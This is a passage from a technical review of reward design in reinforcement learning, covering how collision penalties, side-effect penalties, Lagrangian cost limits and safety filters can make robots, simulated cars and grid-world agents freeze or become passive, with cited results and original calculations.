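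The cars were still far less safe than human drivers, crashing roughly once every 30 minutes. The reward gives them little incentive to improve, because if each failure is a single event, avoiding all the remaining collisions and off-road events would save less than 0.01 points per trip. A designer could raise the penalty at this stage without making parking the better choice, because the agents already drive well enough. By the same arithmetic, driving would still score higher than parking with a penalty of up to about 90 per event.

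The simulator also allows a version without collision penalties, in which a car that crashes disappears and can no longer reach its goal. Driving then never scores less than parking, and the first accidental success is enough to favor driving. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that early in training, most cars disappear within 10 steps, so the simulator spends more time restarting and the agents may rarely reach the situations that come later in a trip.

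## Mobile robots that freeze near obstacles and people

Roboticists use "freezing" for two different faults. The first occurs in planners, the programs that choose a robot's path using predictions of where people and obstacles will be. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described it in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists. The second is the do-nothing policy, which an agent learns because moving has lost it more reward than it gained.

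*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists uncertain predictions as one cause of freezing. If the forecast for each pedestrian spreads out over time, the forecasts soon cover the whole floor. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a planner can freeze even with perfect predictions of where each person will walk. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for them making room.

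Trautman tested several planners in a university dining hall, over 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled cooperation between people and the robot did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

### Telling the two apart

A freeze caused by the planner depends on the situation, so the robot should move again when the crowd thins out. *Frozone* (2020) describes how the robot halts or oscillates when its collision-avoidance software finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. An engineer can see this in the planner's output and test for it by removing the people.

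A robot that has learned to do nothing stands still even in an empty room. The designer can diagnose this by comparing the return from standing still with the return from a scripted drive to the goal, or by retraining with the collision penalty's weight set to zero. If the retrained robot moves, the penalty probably caused the freezing.

The two faults can occur together in a learned policy that drives well in open space but stops near people. *L2B* (2020) notes that crowd navigators trained with deep reinforcement learning also suffer from the freezing robot problem. In *DenseCAvoid*, Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured how often robots froze under three learned policies. One used a depth camera, another added a lidar (a laser range sensor), and the third, their own, also received predictions of where pedestrians would be next. The table shows the results.

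| Distance to the obstacle | Depth camera | Camera and lidar | Camera, lidar and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 53% | 33% | 5% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 27% | 0% | 0% |

The reward gives 20 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 20 for a collision. If we ignore the smaller terms, driving on scores better than standing still forever as long as the risk of a collision is below 50%. A policy without information about where a pedestrian is heading may overestimate that risk and stop. Better information can therefore reduce freezing without changing the reward, although it made no difference within a metre.

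These robots had learned to reach goals in an empty world before their training added obstacles and then pedestrians, so a lack of basic navigation skill does not explain why they froze.

### How the collision weight changes a crowd

The size of the collision penalty affects the do-nothing policy more directly. In a 2022 study, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested different penalties on 12 simulated pedestrians crossing a circle. The pedestrians reliably reached their goals when the penalty was around 0.05 per time step of contact, and performed worse when it was much larger or smaller.

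The motionless crowd described earlier, which had the best energy score, came from a wider test on 50 agents in two crossing corridors, with the penalty set to 20. At penalties up to 1, energy use and collisions changed roughly as expected.

The rest of the reward helps explain these numbers. In the standard version, an agent loses 0.75 points per step for each metre per second by which its speed differs from 1.33 m/s, plus 0.005 for the time. Standing still therefore loses about 1 point per step. Suppose a beginner wanders at 1.33 m/s, never gets closer to its goal and touches at most one other agent at a time. The table shows how much contact it can have before standing still would score better, assuming the other weights stayed the same. (These are original calculations.)

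| Collision penalty per step | Share of steps in contact at which standing scores the same |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never reached |
| 1 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 5% |

With 50 untrained agents in corridors 4 metres wide, more than 5% of steps could easily involve contact. But agents that learned to cross without contact would still score well, so standing still is probably only a local optimum here, and a penalty schedule might have got the crowd moving.

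The decline at very small penalties suggests that the collision penalty was needed in these experiments. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that a designer might hope to leave it out entirely, because bumping into people already slows an agent down, but that indirect loss wasn't enough.

### A small penalty on top of lost time

Indoor robots show a similar effect, though here the indirect loss contributed more to it. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy, RING, on a million different robot bodies to find objects in simulated houses. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the target and declaring that it has, plus a reward for getting closer than before. It loses 0.01 points for each step.

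A collision leaves the robot roughly where it was, so it wastes a step and delays the reward for arriving. This already discourages collisions, even without a penalty for them. Eftekhar and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.1 per collision and compared the versions with and without the penalty in 2,000 scenes, each with a different robot body.

| Measure | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
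|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |
| Success rate | 67.62% | 66.33% |
| Success weighted by episode length | 56.24% | 56.87% |

The drop in success is small enough to be chance, since the sampling error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points with one episode per scene. The increase in collision-free episodes is far too large for sampling error to explain. The score that also counts episode length rose slightly, so the robots don't seem to have become slow or hesitant.

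The collision penalty is small compared with the reward for success, but it is ten times the penalty for a wasted step. This makes it worthwhile to detour around a table, and the trip is still worth making. A robot that succeeds in two thirds of its episodes earns an average of about 6.7 points for arriving, and 67 collisions per episode would cancel that. A robot that gives up by immediately declaring success scores about −0.01.

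This doesn't show that a penalty of 0.1 would be safe for an untrained policy. RING first learned by imitating expert trajectories, generated by a program that favored paths far from obstacles, and then trained by reinforcement learning for 40 million steps. The policy could already navigate when it first encountered the penalty, so it skipped the stage at which penalties most easily teach an agent to stand still.

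Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested whether a larger collision penalty would make a simulated robot arm keep further from obstacles. The arm had to reach past two pillars it couldn't observe. Multiplying the penalty by 25 to 50 produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten runs. As with crash penalties for cars, a near miss loses no points, so an arm that is penalised for time gains no reward by leaving a gap.

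Hao had more success with a penalty that starts 80 mm from the pillar and grows as the arm gets closer. This increased the minimum clearance from 9.6 to 47.9 mm and made the path about 19% longer. The arm also lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, so it couldn't avoid all penalties by staying still.

### Learning to predict collisions before paying for them

When a robot must learn from scratch, the designer can delay the penalty. Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for robots that use a camera to search rooms for an object. The robot can move forward 25 cm, turn, tilt its camera or signal that it has finished.

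Only moving forward can cause a collision, so a collision penalty makes every forward move look bad to a robot that hasn't yet learned to tell a clear path from a blocked one. If 20% of its forward moves hit something and each collision loses 0.5 points, moving forward loses an average of 0.1 points to collisions, while turning on the spot loses none. Once the robot can tell which forward moves are risky, it can keep making the safe ones.

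Wang and colleagues therefore split training into two stages:

1. For the first million episodes, the robot explores with no collision penalty. A separate network learns to predict from the camera images whether moving forward will cause a collision. Its output doesn't reach the policy yet.
2. For the next two million episodes, each collision carries a penalty of 0.5, and the policy receives the predicted probability of a collision as an extra input. The predictor itself stops learning.

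The predictor learns from the robot's own collisions, so the first stage has to allow many of them. The robot hand also learned to predict its impact penalty, but it was rewarded for errors in its predictions, while this robot uses the predictions as warnings.

The main measure is the share of episodes in which the robot finds the object without colliding with anything. The table gives simulation results averaged over five training runs, and results from 15 trials per method on a real wheeled robot. The simulated and real tests used different underlying navigation models.

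| Training | Collision-free success, simulated test rooms | Successes on the real robot, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 60.0% | 0 |
| Penalty from the start | 61.2% | 1 |
| Predictor without a penalty | 60.2% | Not tested |
| Two stages without a predictor | 63.3% | 4 |
| Two stages with a predictor | 65.3% | 12 |

In simulation, delaying the penalty contributed more to the improvement than the predictor did. Wang and colleagues also tested the full method on seven combinations of navigation model and dataset, and it raised collision-free success in all of them, by 2.1 to 8.5 percentage points.

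However, the penalty applied from the start was 0.1 in simulation, while the two-stage method used 0.5. The larger penalty may account for some of the improvement, and without a run that applied 0.5 from the start, we can't tell how much the delay helped.

In the real-robot tests, a lidar supplied the collision signal because the camera-based predictions were less reliable outside simulation. The two-stage version without a predictor did not receive this signal, so the difference between 4 and 12 successes may be largely due to the extra sensor. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance.

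Wang and colleagues say the early penalty had weak results because it makes robots overly conservative. But they don't report how often robots stood still or ran out of time, and their main measure counts collisions, timeouts and wrong declarations of success all as failures. The early penalty slightly raised average success in simulation, so it evidently didn't teach those robots to do nothing. It made the real robot oscillate near obstacles, which is closer to freezing.

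### When every collision ends the episode

Both RING and the camera-guided robots could carry on after a collision. Many other projects end the episode and move the robot to a new starting point, which limits what a beginner can learn. Suppose a route passes three obstacles and the robot has an even chance of hitting each one. With a reset after every collision, it gets past all three in only one episode in eight. If it could hit one obstacle and still carry on, it would get past all three in half of its episodes. (This is an invented example, and it assumes that the robot gets around an obstacle after hitting it.)

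*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on robots that navigate with lidar. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a collision and earns a small reward for progress. Without the reward for progress, the robot would again need a 50% success rate to break even.

Their method gives the robot a collision budget, K. After each collision before the K-th, the robot stays where it is and tries again. The environment resets only after the K-th collision, on arrival or when time runs out. With K = 1, this is the usual immediate reset.

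The learning algorithm still treats each collision as the end of an attempt. It assigns the move that caused the collision a value of −10 without adding later rewards, which could otherwise offset the penalty. The method also leaves the first collision-free step after a collision out of the replay buffer, because any collision ends the episode in the final tests and the robot never has to continue from there. The collision penalty is therefore as severe as before, and the method mainly changes the experience the robot collects.

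Wang and colleagues trained ten robots with each method for 50,000 steps and tested them on 50 tasks in each of two maps.

| Measure | Immediate reset | Budget of two collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the training map | 93% | 96% |
| Success in an unseen map | 74% | 80% |
| Average speed in the unseen map | 0.34 m/s | 0.37 m/s |
| Average episode length in the unseen map | 82 steps | 51 steps |

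The larger benefit came early in training. Robots with a budget of two reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner in both maps. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a second simulator.

With a very large budget of K = 50, the success rate stayed below that of immediate resets throughout training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot stuck against a wall fills its replay buffer with nearly identical collisions. When they discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had barely changed since the previous collision, the final success rate depended much less on K.

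They measured success, speed and episode length, but not freezing, and counted timeouts and collisions together as failures. The speeds put a rough limit on how often robots could have stood still. The top speed was 0.5 m/s, so an average of 0.34 m/s means robots were motionless for at most 32% of all test steps. A robot that never moves uses the full 200 steps, so at most about 13% of the episodes in the unseen map could have been entirely motionless with immediate resets, and about 7% with a budget of two. These limits are this report's own calculations. Most of the robots were clearly not following a do-nothing policy under either method, so the experiment shows that resets slow learning but not that they cause idleness.

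Letting an episode continue after a collision can also teach a robot to recover. In one of Eftekhar and colleagues' tests, a tall robot with a low camera tried to drive under a bed, hit it and then went around. The expert trajectories contained no such behaviour, so the policy must have learned it during reinforcement learning. It could not have done so if every collision had ended the episode.

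## Safety penalties and cost limits that make agents passive

Collisions are easier to penalise than damage that nobody thought to list, because everyone knows what a collision is. One simple way to cover unlisted damage is to penalise every change to the agent's surroundings, but this discourages nearly all work because most useful actions change something.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test for such penalties, set in a grid world whose cells follow Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies when it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. In creation tasks, it earns 3 points for each live cell it adds to a goal square. In removal tasks, it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if its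 work comes undone. Reaching the exit earns 1 more point.

Fragile green patterns surround the goals. They don't affect the task reward, but a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells.

During training, the agent loses λ points for each cell that changes from its starting state and regains them if the cell changes back. Goal squares and the agent's own position don't count. If we ignore discounting, filling a goal square is worthwhile only if it permanently disturbs fewer than 3/λ other cells. For removing a red cell, the limit is 1/λ. At λ = 1, one disturbed cell therefore cancels the reward for removing a red one. (These are original calculations.)

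### Where the SafeLife agents became passive

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO at γ = 0.97 and tested them on 100 fixed levels per task. They measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted, so an idle agent gets a side-effect score of zero.

The last column of the table is an original calculation. It applies the scoring formula from Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, the web page for the benchmark:

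score = 75 × task completed + 25 × (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 × side effects

A perfect agent scores close to 100 and an agent that does nothing scores 0.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Average steps (limit 1,000) | Side effects on green cells | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 48% | 499 | 0.35 | −21 |
| | 0.5 | 48% | 569 | 0.33 | −19 |
| | 1.0 | 42% | 773 | 0.21 | −5 |
| | 1.5 | 26% | 980 | 0.13 | −6 |
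| | 2.0 | 27% | 978 | 0.13 | −5 |
| Removal | 0 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 | 26 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 87 | 0.21 | 33 |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 153 | 0.19 | 36 |
| | 1.5 | 49% | 566 | 0.12 | 24 |
| | 2.0 | 53% | 562 | 0.10 | 31 |
| Creation with spawners | 0 | 48% | 867 | 0.27 | −15 |
| | 0.5 | 39% | 999 | 0.22 | −15 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 996 | 0.23 | −24 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 1,001 | 0.07 | −12 |
| Removal with spawners | 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 23 |
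| | 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 7 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | −1 |

On levels without spawners, a λ of 1 gave a fair compromise. Wainwright and Eckersley report that with higher values, agents tended towards inaction and didn't complete their goals. At λ = 2, the removal agent averaged 562 steps with a standard deviation of 411, so it probably finished some levels quickly and got stuck in others until time ran out.

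With spawners and λ = 1.5, the removal agent did almost nothing. It completed 1% of its task and barely touched the green cells. Its side effects on the yellow cells were 0.11, but this measure is about 0.1 even when nobody touches them, because the yellow patterns are random.

Spawners change cells whatever the agent does, so an idle agent loses points too. Most of the loss comes soon after a level begins, and training treated the levels as one continuous run, so finishing a level led straight to the next level's penalties. If a spawner quickly changes 30 cells, for example, the agent loses 15 points in the new level at λ = 0.5, while reaching the exit gives it 1. The results fit this explanation. At λ = 0.5, the removal agent still did 70% of its task, but its average time rose from 131 steps to 988, so it hardly ever left a level before the limit. It stayed active during that time, and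 its side effects on the yellow cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91 because clearing them brought the board closer to its starting state.

Wainwright and Eckersley raised λ slowly to its final value in every run with a penalty. The ramp evidently didn't keep agents active at λ = 1.5 with spawners. They didn't compare it with a constant λ, so it may still have helped at lower values. The final penalty may have outweighed the available reward, as with Freitag and colleagues' robot arms at the highest penalty weight. The random penalties may also have obscured the task reward, so that the agents forgot how to earn it.

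Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a later sweep on the levels with spawners. In the removal task, the value of λ made little difference when λ was small. Above about 0.35, the task reward dropped quickly, and side effects fell to near zero only after performance had collapsed, so no value gave both good performance and safety. In the creation task, every agent in the sweep scored below zero, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten all of them.

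### Discounting, navigation and the choice of baseline

The discount factor affects SafeLife agents in an unusual way because they lose points when a pattern they built falls apart. Suppose an agent earns 3 points for filling a goal square and loses them 20 steps later. The discounted total is

3 × (1 − γ²⁰)

This is 1.37 at γ = 0.97 but only 0.06 at γ = 0.999, so a far-sighted agent has little reason to build anything until it can build patterns that last. Cells next to an agent can't change, so an agent can hold a finished pattern in place by standing beside it. Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents with small discount factors often got stuck guarding patterns this way. They settled on 0.97 to limit both problems.

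The navigation task has no patterns to build, so a higher γ might have helped agents find distant exits. Weights & Biases tested combinations of λ and γ and found that γ had only a weak effect on the score and λ a much stronger one. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the agents never learned, at any setting, to walk through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones.

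In Wainwright and Eckersley's own navigation test, agents reached the exit in 64% of episodes without a penalty, but even a small penalty reduced this to 6.7% (λ = 0.1) or 3.4% (λ = 0.2). Side effects rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The penalized agents still damaged their surroundings, so their low success rate is not evidence of passivity.

A better baseline might remove the penalty for changes that the agent didn't cause. The designer could compare the board with how it would look if the agent had done nothing since the start, but this requires a simulation, and small differences grow quickly in a chaotic world. The designer could instead compare each action with doing nothing for one step. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that this can favour inaction when safety requires action. A driver who takes their hands off the wheel has zero impact by this measure, even if the car then crashes.

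### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

In SafeLife, the designer has to guess how many points a disturbed cell is worth. A cost limit avoids that guess. The designer records harm separately as a cost, chooses an acceptable amount d, and trains the agent to solve

maximise expected task reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

An idle agent usually has zero cost, so it meets the cost limit d, but it earns no task reward. Doing nothing is therefore the best permitted policy only if no policy that earns reward can stay within the limit.

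Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safe exploration problems. To test it, they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robots range from a moving point to the four-legged, 12-jointed Doggo. They earn a small reward for approaching a goal and a large one for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. Touching a hazard adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down.

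Most algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty weight λ that training adjusts. The agent maximises task reward minus λ times cost. After each batch of experience,

new λ = max(0, old λ + K × (average cost − d))

where K sets how fast λ changes. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so it works as an automatic penalty schedule.

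Performance-based schedules for legged robots raise the penalties when a robot does well, but a multiplier rises fastest when the agent is least safe, usually at the start of training.

In an invented example, the limit d is 25, K is 0.002 and λ starts at 0. A beginner agent that moves earns 10 points of task reward per episode and has a cost of 75, so moving scores higher than idling only while λ is below 10/75 ≈ 0.13. The policy takes a few updates to respond to the growing penalty.

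| Update | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ | Better for a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | +0.10 | 0.10 | Moving |
| 2 | 75 | +0.10 | 0.20 | Idling |
| 3 | 75 | +0.10 | 0.30 | Idling |
| 4 | 50 | +0.05 | 0.35 | Idling |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0.35 | Idling |
| 6 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.30 | Idling |
| 7 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.25 | Idling |
| 8 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.20 | Idling |
| 9 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.15 | Idling |
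| 10 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 | Moving |

At the fifth update, the cost has reached the limit, but λ is at its highest, so the agent keeps cutting its cost until it stops moving. A competent agent that earned 20 points at a cost of 20 would meet the limit and score higher than idling at any λ below 1. The penalty makes the beginner stop moving before it has had enough practice to become that competent.

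The cost can exceed the limit d by any amount but can fall below it by at most d. If d is 25, a beginner with a cost of 525 would raise the multiplier λ 20 times as fast as an idle agent lowers it, so 10 updates at that cost would take 200 idle updates to undo. If d is 0, λ can never decrease.

If the agent stays idle and the cost limit is above 0, the multiplier λ eventually falls back to 0. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so it has another chance to learn to move, which it wouldn't have under a fixed penalty. Whether it starts moving again depends on how much exploration noise it has left. If it does, its cost may rise above the limit and the cycle may repeat.

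### Damping the multiplier

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that cost overshot or oscillated in most Safety Gym environments with the ordinary update of λ. They point out that λ adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. A controller that reacts only to accumulated error typically responds late and then overshoots.

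They added two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × (cost − d) + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds to the current violation. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds only when cost is rising, so it can act before the agent reaches the limit.

With the same sequence of costs as in the table, K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.001 and no derivative term, λ drops to 0 as soon as the cost first reaches 0, because the accumulated part of λ is then 0.15 and the proportional part is −0.25. With the ordinary update, λ stays too high for a beginner until the tenth update. However, proportional control also makes λ jump to 0.55 after the first batch, more than four times what the beginner can tolerate. It should therefore shorten any idle period, but a large K_P could also make that period start sooner.

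Stooke and colleagues tested proportional control on four tasks, with four runs per setting. It damped the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. With the ordinary update, a larger K_I also removed the oscillations but lowered returns. On a task where Doggo has to press buttons, K_I = 0.1 made λ swing between extremes.

These swings matter because the agent learns from

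(1 − u) × task reward − u × cost, where u = λ/(1 + λ)

Freitag and colleagues used the same weighting, with w in place of u. When u is close to 1, the agent learns almost nothing about its task. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower returns to these swings, and they found that a steadier multiplier let the agent learn from reward in every update. They don't report any agent that stopped moving, so this is evidence that an unstable multiplier slows task learning, but only indirect evidence that it causes idleness.

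The size of the task reward also matters. Dividing all rewards by 10 has the same effect on learning as making the controller's settings 10 times larger, so a multiplier that works well on one task may overreact on another. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost's part of each update by the ratio

size of the reward gradient / size of the cost gradient

With this correction, training went almost identically when they made the rewards 10 times larger or smaller. The correction might also help an agent early in training, because if the task reward gives only a weak learning signal then, the ratio shrinks the penalty to match. They didn't test that separately.

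Other researchers have had less success with these extra terms. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. The paper compares this method with several others and reports no significant difference between the ordinary multiplier and the version with extra terms, even after much tuning. The table shows training results on Safety Gym's Car Goal task.

| Method | Task reward | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
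|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Multiplier with extra terms | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| Remaining allowance in the observation | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

The last method cut the average cost by about 99% and the task reward by 5%, a drop in reward well within the spread between episodes. These agents were clearly still driving to their goals. On this task, at least, an agent can be very safe without becoming passive, so a designer whose agent goes idle under a strict limit should suspect the training method first.

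### The penalty that safety needs and the penalty a learner can bear

A fixed penalty can also lead to a safe policy if it is large enough. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out how large it has to be for systems without randomness in which some states count as failures. A state is viable if the agent can avoid failure forever from there. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has not failed yet, but its state is no longer viable.

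Suppose that every non-viable state leads to failure within T steps. Massiani and colleagues prove that the best policy avoids failure from every viable state if the penalty is above

p* = [R × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V] / γ^T

Here R is the highest reward per step that an agent can earn once failure is unavoidable. V is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any viable state. D is the best immediate reward for an action that leaves the viable states minus the worst for one that stays within them. The bracket measures how much the agent could gain by leaving. Dividing by γ^T offsets discounting, because the penalty may arrive T steps after the agent leaves.

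The table gives original calculations for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, with R = 1, D = 1 and V = 0.

| Discount factor | Longest time to failure | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 13 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 177 |
| 0.99 | 500 steps | About 15,300 |
| 0.9 | 100 steps | About 420,000 |

A smaller penalty may be enough in practice, since the formula assumes the worst case throughout. The threshold p* is always finite. Above it, the best policy is the best of the safe ones, and a larger penalty does it no harm because it never incurs the penalty. If a safe policy does the task and earns more than standing still, no failure penalty, however large, can make doing nothing the global optimum.

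Like the beginner drivers, a learner that still fails may become passive unless the penalty is much smaller than the guarantee requires. Suppose moving earns 5 points per episode before penalties, idling earns 0, and the learner's discounted chance of failure when it moves is 50%. Moving is better only while the penalty is below 10. With γ = 0.99 and up to 100 steps to failure, the guarantee requires a penalty of 177, almost 18 times as much. Massiani and colleagues note that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration, and suggest that the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best. A schedule could start the penalty below 10 and raise it above 177 by the end of training.

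Their guarantee also depends on ruling out failure completely. If some risk is acceptable, a fixed penalty may not be able to produce the right amount of it. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to a penalty p. With a discount factor of 0.1, the value of taking the risky action with probability θ is

0.1 × θ × (1 − 0.1p)

The designer's risk limit allows θ to be at most 0.1. But the agent scores best by taking the risk every time if p is below 10, and by never acting if p is above 10. If p is exactly 10, every θ scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.1.

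SafeLife's removal task showed a similarly abrupt change between unsafe work and safe inaction, though that environment is far more complicated and the change may have other causes. The example also shows why the multiplier λ may keep oscillating. The best policy switches completely whenever λ crosses the critical value, and the agent meets the limit only if training averages the two extremes.

### Correcting dangerous actions during training

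A safety filter keeps an inexperienced agent safe without a larger penalty. The agent proposes an action, and the filter changes the action only if it would lead to danger. The agent can then practise the task without crashing, just as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' planner lets a driving policy learn without an enormous accident penalty.

Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, tested a filter on a simulated model ship that follows a path around obstacles. At each step, the filter predicts the ship's motion over the next 25 seconds and finds the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps the ship at a safe distance and able to stay safe afterward. The filter penalizes changes to thrust more than changes to turning force, so it tends to steer the ship around an obstacle rather than slow it down, which helps the ship keep moving.

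On paths with stationary obstacles, agents with the filter never crashed during training, while ordinary PPO agents crashed in about 40% of episodes over the first 200,000 steps. The filter also gave the agents more experience of dangerous situations, because one episode could contain several near-collisions instead of ending at the first.

However, an agent that never crashes never receives the collision penalty, so it may learn to rely on the filter. To prevent this, Vaaler and colleagues used one penalty that grows as the ship approaches obstacles and another that grows with the size of the filter's corrections. After training the agents with the filter on, the researchers switched it off for 100 test episodes with stationary obstacles to see what the agents had learned.

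| Penalties during training | Episodes without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| Nearby obstacles and filter corrections | 99% |
| Nearby obstacles only | 99% |
| Filter corrections only | 94% |
| Neither | 23% |

The agent learned very little about avoiding obstacles from the filter alone. With either penalty, it learned most of this skill. The penalty for nearby obstacles worked slightly better because it gave the agent a signal before the filter had to intervene. The filter therefore replaced the crash penalty early in training, but the designers still had to add and tune a penalty for the filter's corrections.

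A ship that never moved would also avoid every stationary obstacle, so the 99% doesn't by itself rule out passivity. The path reward leaves some room for it, since a ship exactly on its path gets γ_r points per step when stationary and 1 + 2γ_r at full speed, where γ_r is a positive constant. But the agents in separate tests with the filter on had not learned to stay put, because they completed every path in all three types of randomly generated scenario.

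The filter can still stop a ship. In a simulation of the Sørbuøya area, which has hundreds of small islands, some ships with the filter avoided collisions but never reached the goal. The required safety distance blocked every route forward. A feasible path existed, but the agents had rarely needed to turn back during training. This is closer to a planner freezing in a crowd than to a do-nothing policy. Changing the penalty weights wouldn't open the route, so the remedy is a smaller safety margin or more practice at backtracking.
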